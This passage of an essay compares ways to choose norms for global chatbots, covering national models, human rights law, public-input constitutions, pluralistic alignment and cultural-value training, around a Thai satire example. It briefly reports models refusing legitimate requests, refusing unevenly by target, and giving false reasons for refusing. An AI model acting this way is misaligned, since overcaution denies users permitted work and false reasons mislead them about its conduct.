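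Owning the model also gives a country power over the people who use it. Lu and colleagues list the ability to audit logs as a benefit of control. Storing citizens' questions inside the country protects against foreign surveillance, but it may make the questions easier for the country's own police to obtain. People who fear their own government more than the US government might prefer to have their questions stored in the United States.

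The reply is that foreign companies already make these choices, and nobody in Zurich or Manila can vote them out. This is persuasive in a democracy, where people can use their votes to correct a slanted national chatbot, much as Estonians could correct a slanted tutor. Their influence is still indirect. Researchers drafted the charter for Switzerland's Apertus and tested it on 163 people without a public vote, though the project plans to invite wider participation in revising it. In a country without free elections, citizens can't vote out either a foreign company or their own government, so the reply gives them no reason to prefer the national model.

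Citizens can also leave a company more easily than a state. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can try Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, unless her government blocks them. The danger is therefore greatest where a government builds its own chatbot and also restricts the alternatives. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires people to use its model, so both models compete for users. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 88% of the market for supplying models to businesses.

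Openness also helps, because a government can't easily hide a slant in a model when anyone can examine its data, training methods and charter. All three are public for Apertus, and outsiders can run the model without the state's involvement. The Basel news site Bajour uses its own copy to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

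## Proposals for deciding whose norms a global model should follow

Most countries will not train a model like Apertus, and people in those that do will keep using ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek too. The companies behind these global models still have to pick norms for users who disagree. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have proposed four main ways to do this: take norms from international human rights law, look for principles that people with different moral views could each endorse, ask the public, or give up on a single set of norms.

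To compare the proposals, suppose a woman in Bangkok asks a global chatbot for a satirical poem about Thailand's king. Thai law punishes insults to the king with three to fifteen years in prison. Her poem doesn't call for protest or threaten anyone, and a London magazine could print a similar one about King Charles.

### Human rights law as a common floor

More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference. It also protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers", including in the form of art. States may restrict expression, but a restriction has to pass three tests:

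- A law must set it out, clearly enough for people to know what they may say.
- It must serve an aim on the treaty's list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- It must be necessary for that aim, so a milder measure that would work as well rules it out.

Supporters of using international human rights law argue that a company should not invent norms for the world when governments have already agreed on some. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds states, not companies, but under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. The Oversight Board already judges Meta's decisions on posts by Article 19 of the covenant, which protects freedom of expression.

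A developer could write the three tests into its model specification and have a judge model score answers against them during training. The model would follow a local speech law that passed the tests. If a law failed, the model would write the content anyway or tell the user that the law had prevented it. OpenAI has a similar rule: its models should obey local law only in ways consistent with the company's red lines. But the red lines don't mention freedom of expression, so they set a lower minimum standard than Article 19.

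The best objection is that some states have never accepted the article and others read it differently. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore have not joined. Thailand has joined, but its government says the law on insulting the king protects his reputation, much as libel law protects everyone else's, and the treaty allows limits on speech to protect reputations. Democracies disagree too. Article 20 requires states to outlaw some kinds of hateful speech, and the United States refused to be bound by it where it conflicts with American free-speech law.

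Defenders can reply that some readings of the treaty have more authority than others. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, wrote in General Comment 34 (2011) that heads of state are legitimate targets of criticism, and it expressed concern about laws like Thailand's. The committee's comments do not bind governments, but they carry more weight than a government's defence of its own law. This reply is good against Thailand, which chose to join the treaty, but weak against Saudi Arabia, which did not. A company that applied Article 19 in Saudi Arabia would need a moral argument for doing so.

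Human rights law also leaves a lot undecided, including how bluntly a chatbot should write and what it should advise about a marriage. It does not fully settle the case of the poem either, because Article 19 protects the woman from her government but does not oblige anyone to write poems for her. A magazine may turn down a poem without violating her rights. It would be more worrying if a handful of companies all turned it down, but the treaty was not written with machines that write on request in mind.

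### Principles that people could endorse for different reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed looking for principles for AI that people widely regard as fair. He argued that people disagree deeply about morality and have no agreed way to resolve their disagreements, so even a developer who had found the correct moral theory would have to impose it on people who reject it.

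He drew on two ideas from the American philosopher John Rawls, who had faced a similar problem within a single country. Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same rules for different reasons. A Catholic, a Buddhist and an atheist can all oppose torture without agreeing on why it is wrong. Gabriel treated human rights as one possible subject of such a consensus worldwide. Rawls also suggested choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if nobody knew what their position in society would be. Someone choosing rules for chatbots this way would have to consider that she might turn out to be the satirist, a devoted monarchist or the king.

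He wrote about principles and did not design a training method. A developer could build one by showing draft rules to people from many traditions, asking each person whether they could accept the rules and why, and keeping only the rules that no tradition rejects. Those rules would then guide a judge model, as a constitution does.

Rules that everyone accepts may decide very little. Everyone would accept "be honest," but it doesn't tell a model whether to mock a king, and monarchists would reject "help people ridicule their rulers." In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), for example, Rawls later asked which principles liberal societies could share with decent societies that are not liberal. He counted Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as human rights proper, a list that ends just before freedom of expression in Article 19. He did require decent societies to let people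 dissent and to answer them seriously, but that protects a petition to the king more clearly than a poem mocking him.

Gabriel's defenders can answer that people may accept a fair procedure even when they dislike its result. People may also agree more easily on how a model should refuse than on what it should refuse. The satirist and the monarchist could both accept a rule that a model must give its true reason for refusing. The rule would not make a model write the poem, but it would forbid the false reasons that models gave for refusing in the Oversight Board's tests.

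### Anthropic's experiment with public input

A developer could also ask people directly, on the premise that those who live with a technology should have a say in its rules, whether or not philosophers would approve of their choices. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the best-known attempt, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention and which involved only Americans. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

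The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. On Polis, a website for large group discussions, participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

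A simple count of votes would have let a majority write all the rules. Polis instead sorts voters into groups who vote alike, which here produced two groups with about 65% and 35% of the voters. Each statement's score is then

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose 95% of group A and 60% of group B want a chatbot to write satire about politicians. About 83% of all voters agree, but the score multiplies the two groups' support, which gives 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60). The rule would fail because the cut-off in the experiment was 0.723. If support were equal in both groups, the rule would need about 85% in each to pass.

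The researchers rewrote the surviving statements as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", and used them to train one model. They trained a second on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

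The two models did equally well in mathematics and language, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model matched Americans' answers to opinion polls slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to give a political opinion more often. Following the public's rules therefore made the model's answers less like the public's, which is another reason not to treat a survey match as a sign that people approve of a model's norms.

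*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone else. The group scores partly answer this objection, since a large minority that votes together can block a rule, but a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group has no such protection. The cut-off also becomes harder to reach as the number of groups grows. With ten groups, a rule would need about 97% support in each to reach the 0.723 cut-off. A worldwide version would have to lower the cut-off or, much like the search for principles that nobody rejects, end up with very few rules.

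The organisers also had a lot of influence. They chose the population, wrote 21 example statements, removed proposals and set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would have as many ideas as Anthropic's. They did not ask participants what a model should do when two of their rules conflict. A rule to be respectful and a rule to be helpful could both pass easily without settling how a model should handle questions about the king.

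### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's 2025 survey about its Model Spec had roughly 1,000 participants, who lived in 19 countries and were originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the US, so the other countries averaged fewer than 40 participants each. All participants could read English.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from human preferences, which could have influenced how it interpreted the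 rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that earlier training rather than the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into new rules in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. Staff then reviewed the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), which summarizes OpenAI's announcement, gives the wording of one rule that changed. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new one is the broad-audience rule described earlier. It adds a sentence about topics, politicians and parties, which makes explicit that a user may ask for a flyer against any head of state.

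Many participants also supported letting models tailor political messages to particular people and allowing erotica for adults, but OpenAI adopted neither change. It judged that tailored messages could enable large-scale political manipulation and that erotica needed more work on safeguards. The Model Spec gives the example of a 41-year-old father of two who asks a model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments for the other side but not arguments tailored to him, because someone who wanted to manipulate such a man could pretend to be him.

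That is a sensible reason, and participants who ranked one answer at a time had no occasion to think of it. But it also shows how limited the public's role was. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that OpenAI still makes the final decision. The company didn't ask participants whether its new wording was what they wanted, and it admits that a process with so many automated steps may lack legitimacy. A company answerable for harm can't hand its rules over to a survey, but this makes the exercise a consultation and not a transfer of power. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in.

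### Three forms of pluralism

The proposals above all aim at one set of rules. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) instead describes three ways a model can serve people who disagree without choosing between them.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public treats as acceptable. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective, such as that of a devout Muslim or a Swedish social democrat, when a user or developer asks for it. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would. If 30% of Thais would approve of the poem, the model would write it three times in ten.

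Each aim calls for different training. For the first, a developer would reward answers that cover several views fairly. For the second, it would attach a description of a community to each training example. For the third, it would penalise any gap between how often the model gives each answer and how often the population does. Ordinary human-feedback training works against the third aim because it can turn a modest majority among raters into near unanimity in the model.

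The three forms also suit different uses. A distributional model would be useful to a researcher simulating an opinion poll, but it would make little sense for the woman in Bangkok, because chance would decide whether she got her poem. Showing a range of views works well when she asks whether the monarchy should have more power, but less well when she asks for a poem and gets an essay on satire instead.

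Critics can object that under pluralism somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, which community a user belongs to, or which population to copy. A Thai official might call mockery of the king unreasonable, while a Californian engineer might call the law against it unreasonable. Defenders can reply that these decisions are at least narrower and easier to inspect than a single worldwide rule, and that users can make some of them. A user who tells the model which perspective she wants has not had one imposed on her, but this reply is much weaker if the model infers her perspective from her location.

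### Training a model on one country's values

Two research projects from 2026 show how hard it is to give a model a country's values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built training data from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Three of the four researchers had earlier found that Indian models still leaned towards American opinion.

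The study used only survey questions about what people ought to do, not those about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. A language model turned the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, it wrote one reply that the person would presumably prefer and one that the person would not. This produced about 500,000 examples.

The team then trained a small Llama model separately for each of five countries, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method skips the reward model. It rearranges the formula for the tuned policy given earlier, so that the model's own probabilities take the place of the scores:

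r(x) − r(y) = β × [ln(tuned(x) / reference(x)) − ln(tuned(y) / reference(y))]

The Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap into the probability that a person prefers x to y. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded preferences, which makes the model more likely than the original to give the preferred reply and less likely to give the other.

Agarwal and colleagues gave the models 900 dilemmas and compared their answers with a separate study of national cultures. Training narrowed the gap between model and country by amounts ranging from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Telling the original model the user's country narrowed it by at most 6.3%. In blind comparisons, people in India and Japan picked the trained model's answer as more typical of their country just over 70% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance.

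These gains are real, but they don't show that people want such a model. The researchers asked evaluators which answer was more typical of their country's values, not which they preferred, and used the dilemmas on which the two models differed most. The separate study surveyed middle managers, who may not share the views of farmers or students. The five trained models also kept only about 18% of the variation between the real national profiles. The survey data had preserved this variation, so the loss seems to come from the training method. A simpler method kept 30%.

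The models' positions on equality between men and women barely changed. The researchers suggest that Llama's earlier safety training may have limited the change, since matching some countries would mean arguing that men have more right to a job than women. Their dataset includes such arguments wherever survey respondents held those views, and they leave it to others to decide whether a model should repeat them. Anyone who wants a model to meet a minimum human rights standard and also reflect each country's values faithfully would have to decide that first.

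### Who speaks for a culture?

In the other project, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) question whether survey answers are the right starting point. Their paper, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, presents Re3Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The dataset is meant to define what a model should aim for, and the researchers did not use it to train a model to adopt a culture's values.

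Participants filled in questionnaires about their general values. They then chose realistic situations that they thought revealed something about their culture, ranked the values at stake and wrote the answer they considered right. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This weakens the case for PLURAL, which depends on a model inferring from someone's survey answers how that person would want a dilemma resolved. It doesn't refute PLURAL, because that project used a different questionnaire.

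Participants' priorities also changed with the subject. On personal life choices, they gave independence about three times as much weight as conformity, but on law, rights and social justice they gave conformity more weight. A developer who saw that young Koreans value independence in career advice could therefore be wrong to assume the same about their views on protest.

Differences between groups within a culture, such as the young and the old, were nearly as large as differences between the four cultures. People's own views also differed from what they said their community expects. When Yao and colleagues had language models imitate members of each culture, the imitations were nearly always closer to these reported expectations than to people's own views. They also resembled adults under 45 more than older ones. For Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities better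 than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

So a developer who asks a model to "answer as a Thai person would" may get the view of Thailand found in guidebooks and official speeches. Asking real people is better, but someone must choose them. The project screened participants for nationality, ethnicity, residence, language and how they identified themselves. These criteria are reasonable, but residence would count against an exiled satirist, who may know more than most about how the law on insulting the king affects people. Participants also had to pick situations where they thought their culture differed from others, so the data probably overstates how different the four cultures are.

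A government's claim to speak for a culture is weaker than either of these. A government can say what the law requires, and an elected one can claim a mandate for that law, but this doesn't give it special knowledge of what its citizens find funny, shameful or sacred.

### Majority opinion in an unfree country

If a careful survey found that most Thais oppose satire of the king, there would be a serious case for deferring to them. Many Thais sincerely revere the monarchy. Censorship already restricts what they can say, and a foreign company that ignored them for that reason would be denying them a say as well. Everyone forms opinions under some influence, including Californians. If living under a restrictive law disqualified people's views, most of the world would have no say in how global models behave.

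The first objection is to the quality of the evidence. When one answer to a survey question could lead to prison, the survey can't measure how many people believe the safe answer. The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating one's views under such pressure "preference falsification". The list experiments described earlier found signs of it in Russia and Turkey on offence to religion. Some people who answer sincerely might also think differently if they had ever heard the opposing argument in public.

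This objection applies only where the law punishes one side. Thais can speak freely about divorce, filial duty or the right tone for a chatbot, so the objection gives no reason to discount their opinions on those subjects. A developer could therefore give local opinion substantial weight on them and much less on criticism of rulers. The distinction won't always be clear, since a state that controls its media influences opinion on many subjects that it does not criminalise.

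Even a reliable majority would not settle whether a model should write the poem. A majority has a fair claim to influence what a model says by default, such as whether it makes jokes about the king unprompted, but a much weaker claim over what one adult asks for in private, because the people who object never have to read it. The monarchists' best answer is that people share poems, and that a model that can write thousands of them could change public life in a way one satirist could not.

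### One poem under each proposal

The table shows what the woman in Bangkok would probably get. These are interpretations of the proposals, not test results.

| Proposal | Probable response | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights floor | The poem | The developer accepts Thailand's reading of Article 19 |
| Principles all can endorse | Undecided, but any refusal gives its true reason | Leaving some moral traditions out of the process |
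| Public input | The poem under OpenAI's current rules, unless local law intervenes; perhaps a refusal under rules that Thais wrote | Who votes |
| Pluralism: range of views | Arguments for and against mocking the king, perhaps with a poem | Which views count as reasonable |
| Pluralism: adapting to a community | A refusal or a gentle poem for "Thais"; a sharp one for "Thai student protesters" | Which community the model assumes |
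| Pluralism: matching a population | The poem on some attempts and a refusal on others | The survey the developer uses |

The sharpest conflict is between the human rights floor and adapting to a national community. Under the floor, a Thai user is entitled to the same poem as a British one. A model steered by nationality would treat her differently because of where she lives, even though her request shows that she doesn't share the view it attributes to her. The two proposals are compatible if the user chooses the perspective, or if the model adapts only its tone and examples.

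None of the proposals deals directly with the danger that she could go to prison for posting the poem. A model serves her badly if it doesn't mention this. It could write the poem and add a short warning about the law, which would fit Article 19 and let her judge the risk herself. The company also takes a risk, because Thai authorities could prosecute its local staff or block its service. If it refuses for that reason, it should say so rather than present its caution as respect for Thai culture.

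### Is neutrality possible?

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by being neutral, but philosophers distinguish two kinds of neutrality. A rule has neutral effects if it leaves every side equally well off, and neutral aims if its reasons do not assume that any side is right. Hardly any rule about the poem has neutral effects, because writing it helps the satirist and refusing helps the palace. Writing a mild version also favors the palace, because it lets the palace decide how sharp satire may be.

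Neutral aims are more achievable. A developer can let its model satirize any ruler on request without holding any view about the Thai monarchy. But the rule still assumes that people should be free to mock their rulers, which the monarchist denies. Critics such as the philosopher Joseph Raz have long argued that attempts at neutrality rest on values of their own. Jillian Fisher and colleagues apply this argument to AI in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) and conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, for instance by presenting several views or making sure that users can choose among different models.

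OpenAI accepts that its rule of objectivity may be controversial, because it can leave a model neutral on matters that some people find morally wrong. One of its examples is a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some of their rulings conflict with human rights standards. The rejected answer recommends replacing them with modern courts. The approved answer is fairer, but it still uses international human rights as its point of comparison, and a village elder might have chosen Islamic law.

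The American neutrality rules face the same difficulty, since whoever enforces them must decide which views count as a slant. A more modest standard would treat like cases alike. A model that writes a satirical poem about King Charles should write an equally sharp one about King Vajiralongkorn, and outsiders can test this by changing only the name. This would catch the uneven refusals that the Oversight Board found in Llama and Claude, but not a model that refuses everyone equally, as GPT-5.2 nearly did in the Board's tests. A developer would therefore still have to decide how much mockery of the powerful its model should write.
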